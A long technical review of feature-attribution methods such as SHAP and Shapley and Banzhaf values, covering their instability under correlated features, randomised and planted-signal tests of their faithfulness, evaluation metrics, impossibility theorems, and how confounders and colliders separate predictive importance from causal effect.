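A training program that could choose either feature would build tree A rather than tree B, because a split on $x_1$ removes all the error at once. (A random forest often can't choose, because many versions consider only a random selection of features at each split.) But Filom and colleagues constructed two trees that also compute the same function, and either could easily result from training because the possible first splits leave almost exactly the same amount of error. For 27% of the data, one tree gives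 the two features path-dependent scores of about −0.49 and −0.25, and the other gives about −0.29 and −0.45, so which feature is scored as more influential depends on which tree training produced. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a pair of equivalent trees that disagree even more, with path-dependent scores of opposite signs for the same feature.

In all of these cases, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but for a value function that depends on the layout of the tree. Its scores therefore depend on that layout as well as on the function the tree computes. The marginal version's scores depend only on the function, provided the background data stay the same.

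### How boosting divides credit between correlated features

Retraining a model can change even its marginal scores. Suppose a dataset records the floor area of each apartment twice, in square metres and in square feet. Every split on one column has an equivalent on the other with the same gain, so the program must break the tie, perhaps by column order. If it always picks square metres, the marginal scores give that column all the credit for area. Swapping the columns and retraining reverses the scores, although the predictions for real apartments stay the same. Each set of scores correctly shows which column its model uses, but the choice of column was arbitrary.

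When features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, their gains differ slightly, and sampling noise can decide which one a tree uses. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes that boosting amplifies the effect of this noise. Each tree fits the errors left by earlier trees, so once a tree has used one feature in a correlated group, less of the shared signal remains for the others. The chosen feature supposedly keeps a slight advantage from its own partial fit, so over many rounds the splits would concentrate on the feature used first. In an indirect test, a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible scores of all the methods compared.

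The proposed advantage is doubtful, at least in a linear version of boosting. Let $y = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The best fit on $x_1$ alone has a slope of $1 + \rho$, and boosting adds a fraction $\eta$ of that fit. The remaining error then has a covariance of $(1+\rho)(1-\eta)$ with $x_1$ and $(1+\rho)(1-\eta\rho)$ with $x_2$. The second is larger, so the next round should favour $x_2$. But with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the factors $1-\eta$ and $1-\eta\rho$ are 0.900 and 0.901, and sampling noise can easily outweigh the difference. That noise is enough to make the division of credit arbitrary, whether or not it favours the first feature used.

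### An impossibility theorem for rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, tries to prove that unstable rankings are unavoidable. In the paper, a ranking of features is faithful if it follows the scores of a given model, stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce, and complete if it has no ties. The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher. Under this assumption, no ranking is faithful, stable and complete.

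The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model that scores $k$ higher, so it is not faithful to that model. The argument is correct, but it shows little more than that one fixed ranking cannot match two models that order the features differently.

Caraker and colleagues claim that training always produces such models if the features are correlated and the training procedure is random and treats features alike. Their proof requires that two correlated features never have exactly equal scores, and they admit that their argument for this is informal. The requirement also conflicts with their own idealised model of boosting, in which ties are common in groups of three or more features. It would be enough for the scores to differ in some runs, because a procedure that treats the features alike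 would then score each one above the other in some runs.

A second, more serious gap is that the theorem does not require the features to play the same role in the data. Treating features alike produces both orders equally often only if they do. In the preprint's simulations, two features with a correlation of 0.5 changed places between models about half the time when their coefficients were equal, but never when the coefficients differed by 0.2. The abstract's claim that ranking correlated features "reduces to a coin flip" therefore holds only for correlated features with similar effects.

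Studies of real data differ on how stable feature rankings are. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Padi and colleagues found almost identical rankings across random seeds, parts of the data and both versions of TreeSHAP, even though two of their thirteen features had a correlation of 0.92 in the larger dataset.

The preprint also predicts how unequal the scores become under boosting. It assumes that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. It further assumes that, over $T$ rounds, the favoured feature receives $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and each other feature in the group receives $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. Dividing one by the other gives

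$$\frac{\phi_{\text{favoured}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The ratio thus follows from the assumed split counts, which the preprint supports only with a heuristic argument. At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.26, but Caraker and colleagues measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, in XGBoost models trained on synthetic data. They offer a fitted correction and describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They also checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from the assumed counts, but not that boosting software produces those counts.

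DASH makes SHAP scores more reproducible by averaging them over many models trained with different random seeds. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which two features in a group changed places in the ranking from 18.7% to 3.7%. However, the averaged scores describe the training procedure, not the single model that a bank or hospital uses.

They argue that switching to conditional Shapley values does not help if the two features have equal effects. The order can indeed still change, but the size of the gap between the scores matters too. A model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ has conditional scores of 0.505 and 0.495 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ when the correlation is 0.99, so a change of order between scores this close means little. Their experiment does not test the claim, because it uses the marginal version of TreeSHAP. Two of their tables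 are also inconsistent. For a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the order changed in 48% of comparisons according to one table and in none according to the other.

A further claim concerns experiments that leave the correlation in place. Suppose an experimenter sets $X_j$ but $X_k$ still moves with it, as when a city assigns cat bans to buildings at random but a cat ban nearly always comes with a dog ban. The experimenter wants to know which of the two has the larger effect on the price, $\beta + \delta$ or $\beta - \delta$. The two possibilities predict responses to $X_j$ that differ by only $2\delta(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation that remains after the intervention. According to the preprint, the number of observations must then be at least

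$$n \geq \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\eta)^2\,\sigma^2}{4\delta^2(1-\rho)^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $z_\alpha$ and $z_\eta$ depend on the error rates that the experimenter accepts.

The formula is correct for an experimenter who uses only the assigned value of $X_j$ and the outcome, but it is not a general lower bound. If the experimenter also records $X_k$, the buildings with one ban but not the other provide extra information, and in the preprint's linear model the required number of observations grows only as $1/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.9$, this cuts the requirement to a twentieth. If the city can impose cat bans without affecting dog bans, the correlation disappears and, as Caraker and colleagues note, no longer affects the number of observations needed.

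### Simulations with known coefficients

Cickovic and Serafino tested how well attributions recover a known ranking of features (*Explainability in machine learning*, Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, June 2026). They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the weights defined the true ranking.

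The study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. It then ranked the features with SHAP, permutation importance, partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction changes with one feature) and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single case). Each ranking was compared with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The whole procedure was repeated 500 times. With independent features, the correlation was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

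Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the attribution methods are unreliable under realistic conditions. The simulations support this when attributions are used to find out what drives an outcome. They are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because the true ranking comes from the process that generated the data. If a boosting model relies on a correlated substitute for an important feature, an attribution that describes the model accurately will differ from the true ranking and score badly. If the SHAP scores for the linear regression are marginal, they follow directly from the fitted coefficients, so any disagreement with the true ranking must come from errors in those coefficients or from features that vary by different amounts. Comparing the attribution scores with the effects of changing each fitted model's inputs would have separated errors of the model from errors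 of the attribution.

The post recommends grouping related features and reporting one score for each group. This would solve the problem of the two floor-area columns, because their joint score would be the same whichever column the trees used.

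## How a randomised test of attributions works

To test attributions against interventions, an experimenter decides which effect the scores should predict, chooses the units, assigns interventions at random, measures the outcome and compares it with the scores. Deciding on the effect needs the most care, because scores that predict one effect well can fail to predict another.

### From a named effect to a measurement

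Some models estimate from an ultrasound clip how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The claim that such a model "uses the ventricle" does not specify which effect is meant. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that ablating the ventricle in a clip's two annotated frames and ablating it in the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it. Both experiments are legitimate, but only one answers the question the attribution was supposed to answer.

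The measured effect also depends on what replaces the region. Filling it with zeros leaves a black patch in the ultrasound image, and the model may respond to the patch itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore includes two conditions in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the measured effects within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the altered states, for example on text with masked words. Few existing models meet the second condition, so most tests, like the marginal value function, use unrealistic inputs.

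Many published evaluations check whether the highest scores fall inside a region that a person has marked as relevant, without specifying any effect on the model. Sarpong and Commey object that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness, because a score map can match the marked object perfectly while the model relies on the background.

The units can be features, predictions or whole trained models. If an experimenter ablates 20 features in each of 500 prompts, the 10,000 measurements are not independent, because features in the same prompt share a context. It is safer to calculate one correlation per prompt and treat the prompts as the units. The score should also refer to the same thing that the intervention changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* lists a mismatch between the two as one possible weakness of its test, which scores features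 at the last token (a word or part of a word) but intervenes at all tokens.

What chance assigns depends on the kind of test:

| Test | What chance assigns | What the experimenter measures | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input masks | which inputs keep their values | the model's output | model-level |
| Internal activity | which parts to change, or their new values | the model's output | internal |
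| Planted signals | the labels of the training examples, which a visible mark then follows | how much of the attribution falls on the mark | model-level, in a model trained for the test |
| Real-world treatments | which people, buildings or cells get the treatment | the real outcome | world-level |

In real-world experiments, random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. Pooled CRISPR screens do this for genes by randomising which gene is disrupted in which cell. With a model, the experimenter can run the same input again, and randomisation is useful instead because there are too many possible changes to try them all. A model with 30 inputs has over a billion possible masks, and random draws give a fair sample of them. If the experimenter only wants the effect of changing one part at a time, trying every part is often feasible and makes random sampling unnecessary.

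### Shapley and Banzhaf values as randomised experiments

A Shapley value is itself the average result of an experiment on masks. To find the value for feature $i$, draw a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then include each of the other features independently with probability $p$. Run the model on the resulting set $S$ with and without feature $i$ and record the difference. The average difference at a given $p$ is

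$$e_i(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

and the Shapley value is its average over all $p$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(p)\,dp$$

To see why, take a particular set of $s$ features out of the other $d-1$. For a given $p$, its probability is $p^s(1-p)^{d-1-s}$. Averaging over $p$ gives

$$\int_0^1 p^s(1-p)^{d-1-s}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(d-1-s)!}{d!}$$

which is exactly the weight of that set in the Shapley formula. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, prove the same result by another route. When $p$ is uniform, every set size from 0 to $d-1$ is equally likely, and so is every set of a given size. Their "features" are training examples, so each run of their experiment trains a new model on a random part of the data.

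*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) credits the integral to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and uses it to estimate scores for input features. The algorithm moves $p$ from 0 to 1 in small steps and draws a few random sets at each step. An improved version also uses the complement of every set it draws, which makes the estimates less variable.

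One set of runs can test all features at once if each feature is randomly included or excluded in every run, but simply comparing the runs with and without a feature then gives a biased estimate. Suppose the output is the number of features present, out of two. Runs that include feature 1 tend to have a high inclusion probability $p$, so they also include feature 2 two thirds of the time, compared with one third for the other runs. The difference between the two groups is therefore 4/3, although feature 1 adds only 1. Here $p$ is a confounder that the experimenter introduced. Lin and colleagues remove the bias with a regression that codes inclusion as $1/p$ and exclusion as $-1/(1-p)$. These weights become very large when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so $p$ has to be kept away from those values, and the result only approximates the Shapley value.

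Fixing $p$ at one half gives the Banzhaf value, in which every set of other features has the same weight. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) points out that the average is the Shapley value if all features share one random $p$, and the Banzhaf value if each feature draws its own $p$ independently, because each feature is then present half the time regardless of the others. According to *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021), Banzhaf values are easier to interpret because they are the probability that changing a feature changes the prediction. They equal that probability only for yes-or-no predictions that the feature can move in just one direction.

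Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the total. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that among averages of this family only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, the property that the values add up to the total. For a model that outputs 1 when all ten inputs are present and 0 otherwise, each input has a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/512, so the Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02.

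The result of either experiment depends on what replaces a missing feature. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) allows both the marginal and the conditional value function, but the experiment measures a model-level effect, averaged over many contexts, only when it uses the marginal one.

### Why attribution and ablation can disagree

For inputs of 0 or 1, the product $x_1 x_2$ from the first section is the function AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The function OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. As before, both inputs are 1 in the case being explained, and a missing input counts as 0.

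| | AND | OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of adding one input, $e_i(p)$ | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Banzhaf value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Change from removing one input from the full set | 1 | 0 |

For AND, an input matters only if the other is present, which happens with probability $p$, so $e_i(p) = p$. For OR, it matters only if the other is absent, so $e_i(p) = 1 - p$. Both effects average ½ over all $p$, and both equal ½ at $p = ½$. Ablating one input while leaving the other in place measures $e_i(1)$, which is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The attribution and the ablation result are both correct, but they measure different quantities.

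Large models can behave like an OR function when they contain redundancy. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, the training set contained poisoned images meant to make the model mislabel a test image. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the wrong prediction, so removing any single image from the full set had an effect close to zero. Yet the poisoned images mattered together, since models trained on very few of them did not make the mistake.

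This complicates deletion tests, which remove features in order of their scores and track the output. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) notes that for an OR of two active inputs, such a test makes whichever input is removed first look useless. A random ranking gives a fair comparison, so *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation* goes a little far in saying that deletion curves presume the ranking they are supposed to evaluate. But a deletion curve doesn't measure each feature's effect separately, and if it stays flat at first, the features removed may be redundant. An experimenter who suspects this can measure $e_i(p)$ at several values of $p$, or ablate pairs of features together.

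### Planted signals

With natural data, nobody knows in advance which features a trained network relies on. In a planted-signal test, researchers train a new network on data in which only one known feature can predict the label. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered every image whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that does not use the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%.

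Of the 100 trained networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy and so must have learned to use the alteration. None of the five attribution methods consistently concentrated its scores on the altered regions. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the total attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered scores would have placed 40% there.

The coin flips make this a strong test of what the network needs for its accuracy, but a weaker test of everything that affects its output. A network could use the watermark to choose the label while the rest of the image slightly changes its confidence. Some of the remaining 31% may reflect such changes, and scrambling the rest of the image and running the network again would have shown how much.

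The random labels matter because a network may otherwise reach high accuracy without using all the features its designers intended. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives an example in which objects at the centre and at the edge of an image were both meant to determine the label, but a network reached 100% training accuracy from the objects at the edge alone. An attribution that gave nothing to the centre would have been right about this network but judged wrong against the intended answer. *AttributionLab* avoids the problem by also setting the network's weights by hand, though results for such networks may not carry over to trained ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network can also rely on the absence of a feature. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, the network may rely on the lack of a mark at the top, so attribution to either place can be correct.

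A test can also compare a planted signal with the same signal made uninformative. *Feature salience* (2026) used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs in three versions of the training data. In one, a watermark was informative about the class. In another, half of all images carried it regardless of class, and in the third no training image did. The paper concludes that attributions are driven by how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. However, a high score for the random watermark could be accurate, because a network may learn to detect an uninformative mark in order to cancel its influence on other features.

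### Metrics

Spearman's rank correlation, the most common way to compare scores with effects, uses only their order, not their sizes. Some studies correlate absolute values, which also hides errors of sign. Sign agreement, the share of features whose score and effect have the same sign, detects these errors but must be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 90% of the scores and 90% of the effects are positive, their signs agree 82% of the time even if they are unrelated.

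AUROC, also called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen important feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. The experimenter must decide which features count as important. *FlyHack* (2026) ablated every connection in models of the fly's visual system one at a time and counted the 20 with the largest effects as important. It also reported the share of the 20 highest-scoring connections that belonged to this group. By these measures, attributions found the important connections whichever replacement the ablation used (zero, a mean or a value from another input). But the scores matched the sizes of the effects better when the attribution and the ablation used the same replacement. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the scores can be used as effect sizes.

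Extreme values can make Pearson and rank correlations disagree. *reward-lens* (2026) compared the attributions of 64 components of a reward model, which rates a language model's answers, with the effects of replacing each component's activity. In one comparison, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the rank correlation was 0.125 (p = 0.33). A single component far from the others can produce a Pearson correlation this high, so a scatter plot is more informative here than either correlation.

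### Power, multiple comparisons and controls

If scores and effects are unrelated, the rank correlation over $n$ features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. To be significant at the usual 5% level, it must lie further from zero than about

$$|r_s| > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

This threshold is 0.45 for 20 features and 0.18 for 116. With 20 features, a true correlation of exactly 0.45 would reach significance only about half the time. To reach significance four times out of five, the true correlation must be about 0.6 with 20 features, or about 0.26 with 116. A null result from 20 features is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method fails. The formula is for independent features, and the real threshold is higher when features are correlated.

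Testing many features or methods raises the risk of false positives. If an experimenter tests 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. The same correction applies to comparisons of methods. With ten attribution methods and 20 features, a rank correlation must reach about 0.6 instead of 0.45 to be significant. Corrections reduce statistical power, so it helps to choose one main comparison before looking at the data.

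A negative control checks whether the same amount of damage elsewhere in the model has the same effect. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) ablated internal channels that supported an image classifier's original prediction, which substantially lowered the results of several attribution methods on an insertion test. This test restores parts of the image in order of their attribution scores. Ablating random sets of the same number of channels left the results at about 99.5% of their original level, so the drop came from which channels the experiment removed, not how many.

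A test also needs a positive control, a case in which it should find something. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* explains that a correlation near zero can mean either that the attributions are wrong or that the test cannot detect correct ones. Its control uses pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. In the main version, the edit deletes the only emotionally charged word from a sentence, because a second such word would preserve the sentiment. The control can reveal a broken test more easily than it can confirm that a test works, because the edit establishes a known change in the words but not the true importance of each of the thousands of internal features.

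### A theorem about guessing

Even a perfectly computed attribution may give no information about how a model responds to a change. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for a broad class of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). In a small example, a feature takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and the input to explain has the value 3.

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
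| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output of model A | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Both models output 6 here and 4 on average, so the feature gets a score of +2 in both. But increasing the feature from 3 to 4 raises model A's output by 2 and lowers model B's by 2, and you can't tell from the score which will happen. The same is true of larger models that add up separate functions of several features, because marginal SHAP scores each feature in this way.

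The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature raises the output. Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Someone who ignores the attribution and accepts with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$. The theorem states that no decision rule based on the attribution can guarantee more than this:

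$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

where each term is the worst case over the models that the user considers possible.

The method must be complete and linear, which amount to the efficiency and additivity axioms. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input. The class of models must also be moderately rich, which roughly means that it contains models whose behaviour near the input can vary while their behaviour elsewhere compensates, as in the table. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. For a linear model, the sign of a marginal score and whether the feature is above or below its mean together reveal the direction of the effect.

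Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that nothing in the scores rules out misleading attributions for a typical trained network, but it does not show that attributions for such a network do mislead. To find out what happens when a feature goes from 3 to 4, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model at changed inputs. Caraker and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, concerns one ranking for several models.

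Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend this argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex class than those that fit the prediction alone. A class's complexity is, roughly, how well it can fit random noise. SHAP explanations are informative for shallow decision trees, but not for decision trees in general. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are limited. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input.

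Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees, current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless". This is too strong for anyone who can run the model, because they can test whether an attribution predicts the measured effects on many random inputs. If it does, that is evidence neither theorem takes into account, though only for that model and similar inputs.

### Shapley values and conditional randomisation tests

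Some statistical tests use randomisation without intervening on anything. One is the conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues developed to test whether a feature $X_j$ carries information about an outcome $Y$ beyond what the other features provide. The analyst replaces the column for $X_j$ with each of $K$ random copies, drawn from its distribution given the other features and without regard to $Y$. If the real column is more strongly related to $Y$ than nearly all the copies are, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$.

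A rejection in such a test establishes only an association given the recorded features, because nobody changes a patient's blood pressure and measures the outcome again. In the invented housing market, imposing a cat ban lowers the price, but if nobody had recorded upkeep, the test would link bans to higher prices in a large enough sample.

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, connect this idea to Shapley values. Their test concerns one prediction of a model whose output lies between 0 and 1. For a set $C$ of known features, the hypothesis is that adding feature $j$ leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, with missing features drawn as in the conditional value function. Let $\gamma_{j,C}$ be the feature's marginal contribution to $C$. If each comparison uses a single random draw, the expected p-value satisfies

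$$p_{j,C} \leq 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma_{j,C}$$

For a large $K$, a contribution above 0.95 thus guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05. The Shapley value itself gives a bound for the combined hypothesis that the feature makes no difference to any set:

$$p_j \leq 2\left(1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\phi_j\right)$$

This requires a Shapley value above about 0.975, which few features reach.

The problem appears in an experiment by Teneggi and colleagues, who divided images of blood smears into four quadrants and tested a network that detects malaria-infected cells. When one quadrant contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1, and the test rejected the hypothesis for all eight sets of other quadrants. In another image, two quadrants each contained infected cells and had Shapley values of about 0.5. For one of them, the test rejected the hypothesis only for the four sets that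 lacked the other infected quadrant, as in the OR model. The bound for a Shapley value of 0.5 is 1, so it provides no evidence that the quadrant matters, although it clearly does.

A feature with a score near −1 strongly lowers the model's output. Teneggi and colleagues write that such a feature does not contribute to the model's response, but their test detects only increases. To detect decreases, they describe running the test on one minus the output. The size of a p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect, because any positive contribution, however small, gets the lowest possible p-value if each comparison averages over enough random draws.

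Unlike the original test, SHAP-XRT runs the model on altered inputs, but it can still detect a mere association when it uses the conditional distribution. In the earlier example of a model that ignores $x_2$, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the average output from 0 to 0.8, so the hypothesis is false even though the model never uses that feature. In the blood-smear experiment, Teneggi and colleagues filled masked quadrants with an average over the training images, regardless of the visible quadrants, so those results do concern the network's response to its input.

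## Why predictive importance differs from causal effect

Even an attribution that correctly describes an accurate model can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. This can happen because of a confounder, a collider, a feature caused by the outcome, or a mediator that leaves an earlier cause with no credit.

### Confounding

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation for the SHAP software, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business. They trained an XGBoost model to predict from eight recorded features whether a customer would renew. The simulation also contained two variables that the model never received: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs they ran into.

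In the causal graph, need affects both the discount and renewal, and the discount also affects renewal directly. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Under the simulation's equations, customers with a need of −1 get a discount of 31% on average, and those with a need of +1 get 19%. Raising need from −1 to +1 increases the log odds of renewal by about 2.5. The largest possible discount, just under 50%, increases them by only about 0.175, enough to raise a 50% chance of renewal to 54%. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, although the discount makes each of them slightly more likely to renew.

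| Feature | What the SHAP scores show | True effect on renewal | Double machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | larger discounts lower the prediction | small increase | large decrease |
| Ad spend | more spending raises the prediction | none | no sign of an effect (p = 0.85) |
| Bugs reported | more reports raise the prediction | none | not tried |
| Economy | a better economy raises the prediction | increase | not tried |

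The first three features in the table had the highest SHAP scores, and all three would have led the company to a wrong decision. If the company had assigned discounts at random, it would have found their small positive effect. The scores were negative because, without a record of need, a large discount is a useful sign of low need, and even a perfect predictor would lower its forecast for customers who received one. Similarly, customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and report more of them, so bug reports are associated with renewal even though bugs themselves make renewal slightly less likely.

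Ad spend has a different problem. Its only causes are monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, and the model had both. Given those two features, ad spend adds no information about renewal, so a perfect predictor would not need it. XGBoost's training favours simple models, so it used ad spend, which combines two real causes of renewal in one number. A better model could therefore correct the marginal scores for ad spend, but no improvement in prediction would correct those for discounts.

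Double machine learning can also correct the error for ad spend. It trains one model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders and another to predict renewal from the same variables. It then subtracts each model's predictions from the actual values and estimates how the remaining variation in renewal depends on the remaining variation in ad spend.

The invented housing market shows why this works. Among well-kept buildings, 90% ban cats and the average price is €311,000. Counting a ban as 1 and no ban as 0, a well-kept apartment with a ban, which costs €310,000, is 0.1 above its group's average on bans and €1,000 below it on price. A well-kept apartment without a ban is 0.9 below the average on bans and €9,000 above it on price. In both cases, dividing the price difference by the ban difference gives −€10,000, the true effect of a ban. The same calculation gives the same result for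 neglected buildings.

The discount has the same problem as a ban in a market where nobody recorded upkeep. Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other recorded features, but double machine learning still estimated a large negative effect because none of them fully captures need. The result for ad spend is correct, but its p-value of 0.85 is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. A customer with a monthly usage of 0.5 and no recent upgrade always has an ad spend between 0.45 and 0.495. With so little variation, the method could easily have missed a real effect.

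When a confounder is unmeasured, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment or some partial source of randomness. A company that can't assign a product feature to customers at random can still email a randomly chosen half of them and encourage them to try it. It can also compare customers just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off for receiving a treatment, such as revenue of $5,000 a month.

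The economy is the only feature in the table whose scores match its effect well. It varies independently of every other cause of renewal, much as a randomly assigned feature would. Sarpong and Commey list as an open question whether attribution methods estimate any standard causal quantity, such as an average treatment effect. In this example, the scores come close to such a quantity only for a feature that varies independently of the other causes, and the data alone can't show that a feature does.

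*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the amount of confounding among the recorded covariates. In simulations with known causes, the true confounder received nearly all of it. Variables that affected only the treatment or only the outcome received almost none, and the scores disappeared when treatment was randomised. But the method cannot score unrecorded variables, such as product need.

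### Conditioning on a collider

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against their doctor's instructions. Diabetes ($Y = 1$) has a prevalence of 15%. The amount of carbohydrate at breakfast, $C$, has a mean of 60 g and a standard deviation of 25 g, and does not depend on whether the patient has diabetes. Blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U$$

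where $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Glucose is a collider here, because breakfast and diabetes both have arrows to it. The probability of diabetes given both measurements follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid G,C)}{P(Y=0 \mid G,C)} = \log\frac{0.15}{0.85} + \frac{(G-0.4C-85)^2-(G-0.4C-125)^2}{2\cdot 10^2}$$

$$= 0.4\,(G-0.4C-105) - 1.73$$

For a patient with a glucose of 125 who ate no carbohydrate at breakfast, the log odds of diabetes are 6.27 and the probability is 99.8%. For a patient with the same glucose who ate 60 g, the log odds are −3.33 and the probability is about 3%, because breakfast accounts for most of the high reading.

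The conditional Shapley values for these two patients need only four probabilities each. With nothing known, the probability is 15%. It stays at 15% if only the breakfast is known, and it is 7.3% if only the glucose is known. The score for carbohydrate is therefore

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15-0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.998-0.073) = 0.46$$

for the patient who ate none, and

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15-0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.034-0.073) = -0.02$$

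for the patient who ate 60 g. Across patients, more carbohydrate goes with a lower score, which a careless reader might take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Marginal scores have the same pattern, since an accurate model's prediction falls with $C$ at every level of glucose. As a model-level claim, this is correct.

In a trial that assigned breakfasts at random, the diabetes rate would be 15% in every group, but the analyst would get the right answer only by comparing the groups without conditioning on glucose. Random assignment alone does not prevent this error. Nothing influences carbohydrate ($C$) in the example, so it already behaves like a randomised variable, but it still gets a negative attribution because the model also has glucose as an input.

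Statisticians call a variable like $C$ a suppressor, because including it suppresses noise in another variable. Among patients with the same diabetes status, half of the variance in glucose comes from breakfast. The average readings of people with and without diabetes are 2.8 standard deviations apart when breakfast is unknown and 4 apart when it is known. The idea dates from the 1940s, and its definitions have partly contradicted each other. Martin and Haufe define a suppressor as any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. This definition also covers features that themselves affect the outcome.

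One such feature is body mass index (BMI) in their second simulation, where a BMI of 30 instead of 25 raises the probability of diabetes from 12% to 18%. BMI and diabetes both raise the model's other two inputs, current blood glucose and average blood sugar. Given these measurements, a high BMI is an explanation other than diabetes for high readings, and the Shapley values for BMI turn negative overall. An experiment that raised people's BMI would show more diabetes, so the attribution has the opposite sign to BMI's causal effect.

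Both examples are small and hand-made, but colliders are not rare in larger graphs. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each and measured how a second feature changed the first feature's regression coefficient. The coefficient usually changed a lot when the second feature was a collider on most of the paths through it.

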